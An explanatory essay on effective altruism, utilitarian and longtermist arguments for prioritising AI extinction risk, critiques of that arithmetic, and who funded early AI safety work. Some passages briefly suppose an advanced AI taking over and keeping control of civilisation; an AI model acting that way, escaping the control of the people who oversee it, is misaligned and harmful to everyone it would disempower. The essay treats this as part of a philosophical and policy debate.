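# Effective Altruism's Influence on the AI Safety and Ethics Debate after ChatGPT

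## What are effective altruism, utilitarianism, AI safety and AI ethics?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and research programme whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with their money and time. Over the 2010s, a growing share of them concluded that stopping advanced AI from causing human extinction was one of the best things they could do. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading EA donor, so EA lost a major source of money and a good deal of its reputation. The general public began to take an interest in AI later that month, after OpenAI released ChatGPT on the 30th.

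Effective altruists, utilitarians and AI safety researchers are different groups that overlap, in places heavily. In the debate after ChatGPT's release, people often used the three terms as if they meant the same thing. But many effective altruists are not utilitarians, and people worried about dangerous machines long before effective altruism existed.

### Utilitarianism

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, counting everyone's wellbeing equally. The online textbook chapter *Introduction to Utilitarianism* lists four elements that all versions share. Consequentialism is the view that only consequences make an act right or wrong, and welfarism is the view that only wellbeing makes those consequences good or bad. Impartiality means that it doesn't matter whose wellbeing it is, and aggregationism means that the value of an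 outcome is the sum of everyone's wellbeing.

Adding up wellbeing across people has some odd results. In the encyclopedia entry *Effective Altruism*, the philosophers MacAskill and Pummer (2020) give an example in which preventing a mild headache is worth 0.01 units of wellbeing and preventing a death is worth 1,000. Sparing 200,001 people a headache is then worth 2,000.01 units, slightly more than the 2,000 from saving two lives. Many people doubt that any number of headaches could outweigh two deaths. But most accept some milder form of adding up, such as that saving two million people from losing their legs could matter more than saving two from death.

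According to *Elements and Types of Utilitarianism*, classical utilitarians also accept hedonism, the view that wellbeing consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering, and the total view of population ethics, on which an extra happy life makes the world better. The total view matters more for AI because, on this view, extinction is bad partly because it prevents every good life that would have come later.

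### How effective altruism differs

William MacAskill, who co-founded effective altruism, has worked to distinguish it from utilitarianism. In their entry, MacAskill and Pummer call equating the two a "category mistake". Utilitarianism is a theory about which acts are right, while effective altruism is a project of finding out how to do the most good and then trying to do it. Someone who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities, but believes she would have done nothing wrong by keeping it, can be an effective altruist even though she isn't a utilitarian.

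In *Defining Effective Altruism*, MacAskill deliberately leaves obligation out of the definition. He argues that any general claim about how much people must give would be far more controversial and would distract from the neglected question of how to use resources best. He also treats "the good" as impartial and about wellbeing only tentatively, so that the movement's members can revise it.

MacAskill and Pummer consider whether effective altruism could justify lying, stealing or hurting people for the greater good. They first reply that a person can pursue effective altruism in part of her life and respect other duties in the rest. They admit that this isn't wholly satisfactory, because someone who pursued it all the time might still break those duties. So they define effective altruists as people who try to do the most good "without violating constraints".

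EA writers also appeal to moral uncertainty, the subject of MacAskill's doctoral thesis. A person who doesn't know which moral theory is correct can divide her confidence among several and give each some weight when deciding what to do. If she splits her confidence evenly between utilitarianism and theories on which stealing is wrong, she has a reason not to steal even when stealing would raise total wellbeing.

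All this distances EA from utilitarianism fairly well where malaria nets are the issue. It works less well for the far future. An essay on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, makes the point: according to *Effective Altruism and Utilitarianism*, the case for giving 10% of one's income to cost-effective charities holds on a wide range of moral views, while the idea that a small chance of affecting astronomical numbers of future lives can outweigh everything we do for people now generally rests on consequentialism. (Someone who expects AI to kill her own children needs no such premise.)

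### What effective altruists report about their morals

MacAskill and Pummer defend a definition of effective altruism, and they say openly that they are not defending the movement in its present form. In its 2019 survey of the community, Rethink Charity found that 80.7% of respondents identified with consequentialism, mostly of the utilitarian kind. A critical essay on the EA Forum, *Just Say No to Utilitarianism*, puts the utilitarian share at 70%, though its author was unsure what the question had been. The philosophers' distinction between effective altruism and utilitarianism is sound, but by either figure most of the members who answered leaned utilitarian.

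*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 self-identified effective altruists with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 demographically similar members of the general public. Participants completed several tests, including the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. The scale, introduced in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, separates two strands of utilitarian thinking. One is impartial beneficence, which includes the view that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could do others a great deal of good. The other is instrumental harm, which includes the view that harming an innocent person is right if it is a necessary means to helping several others.

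As expected, the effective altruists scored highest on impartial beneficence. They also scored 0.96 standard deviations above the general public on instrumental harm, and 1.18 above the organ donors. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average effective altruist accepted harmful trade-offs more readily than about five in six ordinary people, although the movement's founding texts explicitly reject such trade-offs. The effective altruists also put less weight than the public on reciprocity, deference to authority and property rights, and expressed less moral concern for friends and family.

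Law and colleagues measured agreement with statements, which isn't a reliable forecast of behaviour. They suggest that some respondents may have been signalling a consequentialist identity rather than saying what they would do. Impartial beneficence didn't predict which charities the effective altruists favoured when a real dollar was at stake. Still, the responses suggest that the "constraints" clause describes official doctrine better than members' views.

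### From Singer's pond to longtermism

Effective altruism's usual starting point is *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972), an essay that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote in November 1971, while refugees were starving in East Bengal. Singer assumes that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter or medicine are bad. His principle is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though he will muddy his clothes. The principle makes no exception for distance or for cases where millions of others could help but don't. Singer concludes that famine relief is a duty, and that people who buy new clothes to look well-dressed instead of giving the money away are doing wrong.

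Singer's principle is less utilitarian than its reputation suggests. He excuses a person from helping if it would mean "doing something that is wrong in itself", which leaves room for the sort of constraint that MacAskill and Pummer stated almost fifty years later.

EA's founders also cared about which charities got the money. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked at a hedge fund, started GiveWell to compare charities by results. MacAskill and Pummer cite its estimate that about $3,500 spent on bednets prevents one death from malaria, while the US government typically values a life at around $9.5 million. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and MacAskill, with Ord's wife Bernadette Young, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. It began with 23 members and had more than 11,500 in 2026. The organisation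 names Singer's essay as an inspiration for the effective giving movement. MacAskill and Pummer date the launch of EA as a movement to 2011. In 2012 the Centre for Effective Altruism became the umbrella organisation for Giving What We Can and the careers service 80,000 Hours.

Effective altruists try to be "cause neutral", choosing problems by how much good they can do and not by personal attachment. Singer had argued that distance in space is morally irrelevant. Some effective altruists extended this argument to distance in time and adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism is the view that it is the most important one. MacAskill made the case for longtermism to a general audience in *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022, three months before FTX collapsed.

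Effective altruists as a group still support other causes alongside AI safety. Rethink Priorities, the research group that runs the community survey, asked respondents in 2024 how they would divide the movement's resources. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that they gave on average 36.6% to people alive now or soon, 35.0% to longtermist causes and 24.3% to animals. About 70% rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about the same share did so for global health and poverty, which had been well ahead in 2015. The most engaged members favour AI more strongly and are more likely to work full time on a cause, so the movement's professionals probably focus more on AI than its average donor does.

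*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports demographics from the same survey. Respondents were 68.8% men, 75% white and 70% left-leaning, with an average age of 32.4. Only 4.5% placed themselves on the right, and close to half were vegan or vegetarian. These figures describe the about 2,000 people who answered and may not represent all effective altruists, since there is no complete list to sample from. The movement seems to have recovered some of its growth since FTX collapsed. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues) reports that 25% more people engaged with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes in 2025, by the centre's own count.

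### Older fears about thinking machines

Others worried about AI before these people did. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if we give a purpose to a machine we can't interrupt, we had better be sure that purpose is the one we want. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any human designs a still cleverer one, and so on. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

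Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded a research institute on advanced AI in 2000 and came to see such systems as a likely cause of human extinction. In 2009 he started the website LessWrong. A community of people interested in reasoning well, known as "rationalists", formed around it, and many of them came to share his fears about AI. By the early 2000s, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom was publishing on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014.

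Ord worked at Bostrom's institute, and many rationalists became effective altruists, so by the mid-2010s the groups had partly merged. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom had made the argument before the EA movement existed, so EA's influence must lie in what its members did with the idea afterwards.

### AI safety and AI ethics

A couple of weeks before ChatGPT came out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a talk about his new job working on safety at OpenAI. He said that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024) recounts this in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and considers the description exaggerated, though less than one might wish.

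AI safety is the research and policy field concerned mainly with severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of control. Its members work on alignment (getting a system's goals to match what people want), tests for dangerous abilities, interpretability (using a model's internals to work out how it reaches its answers) and rules for developers. They publish at machine-learning conferences, in reports from companies and non-profit institutes, and on websites such as the Alignment Forum. AI ethics is the research and advocacy field concerned mainly with the harms of AI systems in use, including issues of bias, labour, surveillance and accountability. Its members include many lawyers and social scientists as well as computer scientists. Its best-known venue is FAccT, the annual conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

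People used to call AI safety and AI ethics the "long-term" and "near-term" camps. Häggström suggests dropping the labels, because many experts now expect the dangerous systems to arrive within a decade.

Researchers disagree about where AI safety ends and AI ethics begins. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *What Is AI Safety?* that many safety researchers would define their field as preventing harm from AI. That definition includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation, yet the same researchers often treat such work as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers to follow the definition in practice, partly because a field's boundaries affect who works together and whose expertise politicians hear. That may be good advice for the field, but the narrower usage is more helpful for asking whether one set of concerns crowds out the other, because the question is hard to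 state when "AI safety" covers both.

Many researchers fit neither label. A team that checks a chatbot for hate speech may also check it for instructions on making chemical weapons, using much the same methods. Engineers who make models robust against hostile inputs are useful to both camps and may feel no loyalty to either. Häggström teaches AI ethics and writes mostly about AI safety.

### What "EA-linked" can mean

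Journalists and politicians often describe an organisation as linked to effective altruism, which can mean three different things. Effective altruists may have founded the organisation, as they did Giving What We Can. EA donors may have funded it. Yudkowsky's institute, for example, is older than the movement but later took grants from Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-linked funder of AI safety, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Or the organisation may have recruited largely from the movement.

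Each of these needs its own evidence. A grant shows that a funder liked a project, but is weak evidence of what the people running it believe. Nolan and Forlini report that many effective altruists have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but that doesn't show that they make up most of any company's staff or have a say in its decisions.

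## How does utilitarian reasoning make AI extinction a priority?

The utilitarian case for preventing extinction from AI joins a moral claim about future people to several empirical claims. In outline:

1. If humanity survives, an enormous number of people could live in the future.
2. Their lives would be worth living on average, and a good life adds the same value to the world whenever someone lives it.
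3. Extinction would therefore destroy far more value than the lives of the people it killed.
4. People alive today can make extinction a little less likely.
5. Advanced AI accounts for much of the risk, and extra money and work do more good there than almost anywhere else.

The claim about the value of future lives follows from the total view. The claims about how many people could live, how dangerous AI is and whether we can prevent extinction are empirical, and a person can accept them without being a utilitarian.

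### What extinction would destroy

In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago.

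Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated the number of lives at stake. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars and that each could support ten billion people. On those assumptions, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling it. If minds could run on computers, the figure would be about 10^29 lives a second.

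Bostrom argued that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and our actions are unlikely to speed up or delay their settlement by more than a few decades. A delay would therefore lose a tiny fraction of the future's potential value, while extinction would lose all of it. By his reckoning, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He advised utilitarians to simplify "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" to "Minimize existential risk!".

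Ten years later, Bostrom (2013) repeated the argument with a much smaller estimate of future lives. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* left out space travel and digital minds and assumed only that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years. If each life lasts about a century, that makes 10^16 lives. Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", tells altruists to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He also gave reasons that don't depend on utilitarianism, such as a duty to pass on what our ancestors built. Those reasons support preventing extinction, but they don't make it overwhelmingly more important than everything else.

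Bostrom used "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, whether or not it still belonged to our species, and he thought some transformations of human nature could be very desirable. Some critics associate such hopes with eugenics, and others conclude that a utilitarian should welcome AI replacing humans.

### One millionth of a percentage point

Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. Bostrom's best-known example applies it to a very small cut in extinction risk. One millionth of one percentage point is 0.00000001, or 10^−8. If extinction would prevent 10^16 lives, then cutting its probability by that much is worth

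10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives,

or 100 million. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the same cut is worth

8 × 10^9 × 10^−8 = 80 lives.

Saving 80 people is worth doing, but bednets could do it for about $320,000, assuming $4,000 per life. Counting future people multiplies the value of the same act by more than a million. A longtermist, unlike someone who counts only living people, can therefore justify spending a fortune on a project that will almost certainly make no difference.

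### Why AI?

Bostrom's arithmetic applies equally to asteroids, plagues and AI. To choose between problems, effective altruists commonly ask about importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem, tractability is how far extra effort would go towards solving it, and neglectedness is how few resources it gets already. They sometimes write the test as a product:

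good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar).

Neglectedness matters because an extra million dollars increases spending by 10% in a field that spends $10 million a year, but by only 0.01% in one that spends $10 billion.

The most influential numbers on importance came from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, or about 17%. AI accounted for about ten of those percentage points, according to *Critical Review of The Precipice*, an essay that disputes his estimates. Ord gave engineered pandemics about 3%, nuclear war and climate change about 0.1% each, and all natural risks together about 0.01%.

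Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, trace Ord's AI figure to two judgments: a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120, and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. They also cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Ord warned readers not to take his figures as objective or precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying that they should "show the right order of magnitude". Even the order of magnitude is hard to forecast for machines that nobody had yet built.

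AI also scored high on neglectedness at the time. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) wrote that Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with AI safety and policy as a key focus, and spent under $30 million a year on them. They called neglectedness crucial to their argument and weren't sure that strong longtermism would hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney likewise hold that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and leave open whether a more expansive form is true.

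Tractability was the weakest of AI's scores. Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence exists for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century, which they regard as highly conservative. They estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes, which would lower the risk by at least 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. Each $100 donation would then have at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing such a catastrophe.

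They compare each option with bednets, which save 0.025 lives per $100 at $4,000 a life. Since they couldn't know how many people will live in the future, they used a main estimate of 10^24, a low one of 10^18 and a "restricted" one of 10^14, for people who doubt that we will ever leave Earth or build conscious machines. Greaves and MacAskill get the following values per $100, in lives:

| Option | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^14 future lives |
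|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the restricted estimate, only AI safety work does more good than bednets. But the AI figure, though the most favorable, also has the least evidence behind it, because it rests on the authors' judgment, while the asteroid figure rests on decades of observation.

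### Counting only people alive today

Utilitarian reasoning can make AI extinction a priority even for a donor who cares only about people alive today. If extinction would kill all 8 billion of us, cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million lives in expectation. Saving that many people with bednets, at $4,000 a life, would cost $32 billion. *The case for reducing existential risks*, from 80,000 Hours, gives the popular version of the longer-term argument, that a surviving civilisation can still solve its other problems, though people can also want to survive for its own sake.

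Shulman and Thornley work out how much the US government should spend on preventing global catastrophes if it treated them the way it treats road accidents. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics, and his 5% for full-scale nuclear war, to get a risk of at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. This puts an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

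They propose a set of precautions, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. To value that cut, Shulman and Thornley reason as follows:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
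- Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
- The Department of Transportation's lowest value for saving a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit about $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

So the precautions pass the test even if foreigners and future generations are given no weight. About 80% of the benefit, measured in years of life, would go to Americans already alive. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more realistic, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

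The 0.1-percentage-point estimate is the least well supported part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit our evidence, and they find it plausible that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand, but they don't offer a full defence of that number. They also value the package as a whole, and AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of its cost, so their result is stronger evidence for preparing against catastrophes in general than for spending on AI safety and governance.

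They prefer this argument to the longtermist one partly because the longtermist one could justify extreme sacrifices. A government that treated the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, and voters would remove it from office. They think a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much and could keep voters' support.

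### Should tiny probabilities decide what we do?

Suppose a donor can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but a donor who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let the thousand die. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to accept such gambles no matter how small the probability. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

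They have two replies. One draws on work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who imagine a chain of gambles that starts with a sure but modest benefit. Each gamble has a slightly lower chance of winning than the one before and a much bigger prize. Anyone with consistent preferences who refuses the last gamble must, at some point in the chain, turn down a bigger prize, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in the chance of winning, which also seems unreasonable.

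The other reply is that the probabilities aren't so tiny. If a billion dollars cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000, spending it is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than wearing a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride is to prevent a death, since the risk of dying on the ride is about one in a million. This argument is fairly convincing for governments. At the same rate, a donor who gives $10,000 has a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference. Greaves and MacAskill are less sure about that case, but they lean towards thinking that our intuitions about such small probabilities are unreliable.

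### Can anyone know the distant effects of what they do?

Greaves and MacAskill themselves give the example of a medieval longtermist, who might have decided that the best way to help the far future was to spread Christianity by force. He wouldn't have thought of speeding up the scientific revolution, and we may be missing something just as important.

They answer that a careful person can include "everything I haven't thought of" among the possibilities and still act on her best guess. The unforeseeable effects of choosing which shop to visit plausibly cancel out. But someone who funds AI safety research is aiming at a particular result, and they think it too pessimistic to insist that she is as likely to make AI more dangerous as to make it safer.

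This reply works better for some projects than for others. Thorstad (2023) notes in *High risk, low reward* that Ord opposes research into deflecting asteroids, because whoever can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. If safety work can backfire even with asteroids, whose orbits are predictable, it can surely backfire with AI, where the people who study the danger often help build the systems.

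Greaves and MacAskill also have some sympathy with the complaint that their numbers are arbitrary. They show that their argument would fail if there were 10^14 future people, the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.001%, and spending a billion dollars removed only 0.001% of that chance. A $100 donation would then save 0.001 lives, fewer than if it were spent on bednets. They call this combination of numbers unreasonable, but acknowledge that the issue is contentious.

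### Do people who never exist lose anything?

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist aren't worse off, so extinction is bad for the people it kills, but the absence of later generations doesn't make it any worse.

Bostrom had considered this view in 2003. He wrote that if extinction cut 40 years from the life of each of the six billion people then alive, it would be a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. He concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian should treat preventing extinction as very important but not as her only priority. Unlike the total view, this view also gives her a reason to want faster progress, which might cure ageing in time for people now alive. She would have to weigh that hope against the danger of going too fast.

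Greaves and MacAskill reply that the future could still hold a large population after an AI catastrophe. An AI that took over might settle the galaxy, and a dictator with a loyal AI might rule a vast population indefinitely. In such cases a large population will exist whether or not the catastrophe happens, and today's choices affect how well it lives, which most views in population ethics count as important. But the AI takeover case depends heavily on whether the machines can suffer or flourish, which many people doubt.

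A simpler way to resist the argument is to value future wellbeing less because it is in the future. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest discount would defeat their argument. They point out that almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting, though in one survey of economists who specialise in the subject, only 38% agreed that this discount rate should be zero.

They also deny that the stakes would justify atrocities. They argue that serious moral constraints may hold however much is at stake, and that there is almost always another way to get a similar benefit. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the guillotine. Choosing a charity or a career doesn't violate any such constraint.

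### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad grants utilitarians their moral theory and objects to their arithmetic. He starts from a simple model in which humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and each century it survives has value v. The chance of surviving a given number of centuries, i, is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

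At a risk of 20% per century, that equals four centuries of human life. At 0.1% it equals 999.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting later centuries. The chance of getting through this century rises by fr. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

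fr × v/r = fv.

Halving this century's extinction risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and eliminating it is worth one century. Later dangers would probably still drive humanity extinct. If the risk is 20% per century, the chance of surviving another hundred centuries is about two in ten billion.

With 10 billion lives and a constant 20% risk per century, cutting this century's risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth about 500 lives, compared with 100 million in Bostrom's example. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad also criticises how Bostrom's figure treats cumulative risk. Humanity would have to survive for a billion years to reach 10^16 lives, and lowering the total risk over all that time is much harder than lowering it for one century.

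Thorstad then tries more generous assumptions. If the value of each century grows linearly, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth gains half a century at today's value. If value grows with the square of time, it gains 4.5 centuries. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, with no growth in value, gains five-ninths of a century. In all these versions, anyone who thinks the risk is permanently high should place less value on reducing it.

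### The time of perils

One assumption does restore the enormous numbers. Suppose the risk stays high for a few centuries and then, if we survive, drops to a very low level for good. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one, and the safe future after it is worth S, the gain becomes

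fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × S.

The first part is always less than one century. The second can be huge, but only if S is large and N is small. For a risk of 20% during the perils and an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, Thorstad gets these gains, in centuries:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
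| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares a person who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should do everything she can to stay alive, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might as well enjoy herself.

Sagan hoped that the danger would pass as humanity grew wiser, but Thorstad finds this too vague to support such a steep fall in risk. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk dwindles. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in this model, while the people most worried about extinction blame technology, and that the model assumes society spends its money optimally. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but a few colonists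 on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligent machine that had already taken over Earth.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils. Bostrom expected a technologically mature civilisation to have superintelligent advice and few dangerous inventions left to discover. Greaves and MacAskill think a superintelligence that gained control could keep it for as long as civilisation lasts. If they are right, superintelligence is a danger humanity faces once, and getting through it safely could be enormously valuable. A person who expects it within decades therefore has a better answer to Thorstad than one who mainly fears plagues or nuclear war, which could threaten every century. But her answer relies on two forecasts, that AI is dangerous and that it would end the time of perils.

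### Moral theory or risk estimate?

Utilitarian reasoning ranks AI above other extinction risks only because of estimates of how likely each catastrophe is and how cheaply we can prevent it. More future people raise the value of preventing any extinction by the same proportion. In Greaves and MacAskill's figures, AI work is therefore 5,000 times as valuable as pandemic work whether the future holds 10^14 people or 10^24.

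The theory matters more in the choice between AI safety and bednets, but how much it matters depends on the risk. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, $1 billion cuts the risk by one in 100,000. Counting only people alive today, that saves 80,000 lives at $12,500 each, about three times the price of saving them with bednets. If we replace their 0.1% risk with Ord's 10% and keep everything else the same, the billion dollars saves 8 million lives at $125 each, and AI safety is more than thirty times cheaper than bednets. The two break even at a risk of about 0.3%. (All this supposes that the catastrophe would come while most people now alive are still living. If it came in ninety years, there would be few of them left to save.)

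A donor who accepts Ord's estimate and believes that safety work can reduce the danger can prefer that work to bednets without relying on longtermism. A donor who thinks the risk is far below 0.3% needs longtermism to justify the same preference, along with some reason to expect that later centuries will be safer. A utilitarian who put the risk from AI at one in a million, and expected every later century to carry Thorstad's 20% risk, would fund bednets instead.

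## Who paid for AI safety, and how much?

Effective altruists had arguments for funding AI safety well before they put much money into it, and Elon Musk provided most of the money for the field's first formal grant programme. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit then run entirely by volunteers, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Musk afterwards gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, as Galef announced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (2015). Musk wasn't an EA donor, and his gift was several times larger than anything effective altruists spent on AI that year.

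Since then, a few very rich people have supplied most of the money for AI safety. The largest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who give through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has given steadily for years. Sam Bankman-Fried gave large sums for most of 2022.

### Early grants

FLI received nearly 300 applications and funded 37 projects, ranging from teaching machines human preferences to keeping weapons under human control. Musk's gift covered about $6 million of this first round. Open Philanthropy, which began funding AI safety that year, thought too many good proposals would go unfunded and added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the total.

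Open Philanthropy's staff also reviewed applications, with help from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded Anthropic, and attended the meeting where the winners were chosen. Musk had required FLI to spend his money evenly over three years, so the staff suggested that some applicants extend shorter projects to fit, and many did. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. The staff thought this advice might have driven away some strong teams at leading institutions, and might partly explain why the winners included so little work on deep learning, the technique behind ChatGPT.

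In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, a much bigger grant of $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) argues that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that worked only on risk. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which included a board seat for its director, Holden Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

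Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined, by Hoffman's count in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). Hoffman argued that OpenAI was mainly getting an endorsement. Seven months later, Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute got an eighth as much, $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. If Hoffman's count is correct, most of what Open Philanthropy had given for AI safety by early 2017 went to a laboratory that Open Philanthropy itself described as working mainly on advancing AI, so totals for AI safety funding depend heavily on whether they include that grant.

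Most of the early grants were far smaller. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that a $250,000 grant in 2019 helped start what became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers whose first cohort had five fellows. His claim that Coefficient "jumpstarted" the field from 2015 is fair for training programmes and small research centres, which had few other backers, but Musk paid for most of the first round of academic grants.

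Some of Tallinn's money reaches the field through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which calls itself a "virtual fund" because it organises applications and evaluations while donors make the gifts. It started in 2019 with about $2 million that Tallinn had given to another non-profit. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, Tallinn and a group of recommenders each estimate how much good extra money would do at each organisation, and the fund uses those estimates to calculate the recommended grants. Tallinn's priorities include legal restrictions on AI, such as liability laws, speed limits and off-switches.

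### The FTX Future Fund

Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, the FTX Future Fund, opened in February 2022. It aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million. By the fund's count, about $20 million of this went to AI, $30 million to preventing pandemics and recovering from catastrophes, and $34 million to effective altruism itself. Greaves and MacAskill had put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI at under $30 million a year, so the FTX Future Fund gave at least two-thirds of that annual amount in four months.

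The fund moved quickly by letting more than 100 "regrantors" propose grants, each from a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. Its staff checked the proposals for conflicts of interest and possible harm, usually within 72 hours. The fund didn't publish a list of regrantors. Some effective altruists defended the secrecy, arguing that applicants would otherwise flatter the regrantors and tailor projects to their tastes, but it also gave an advantage to anyone who already knew one. People without such contacts could apply through a three-week open call, which drew over 1,700 applications. The fund accepted 69 of them, about 4%.

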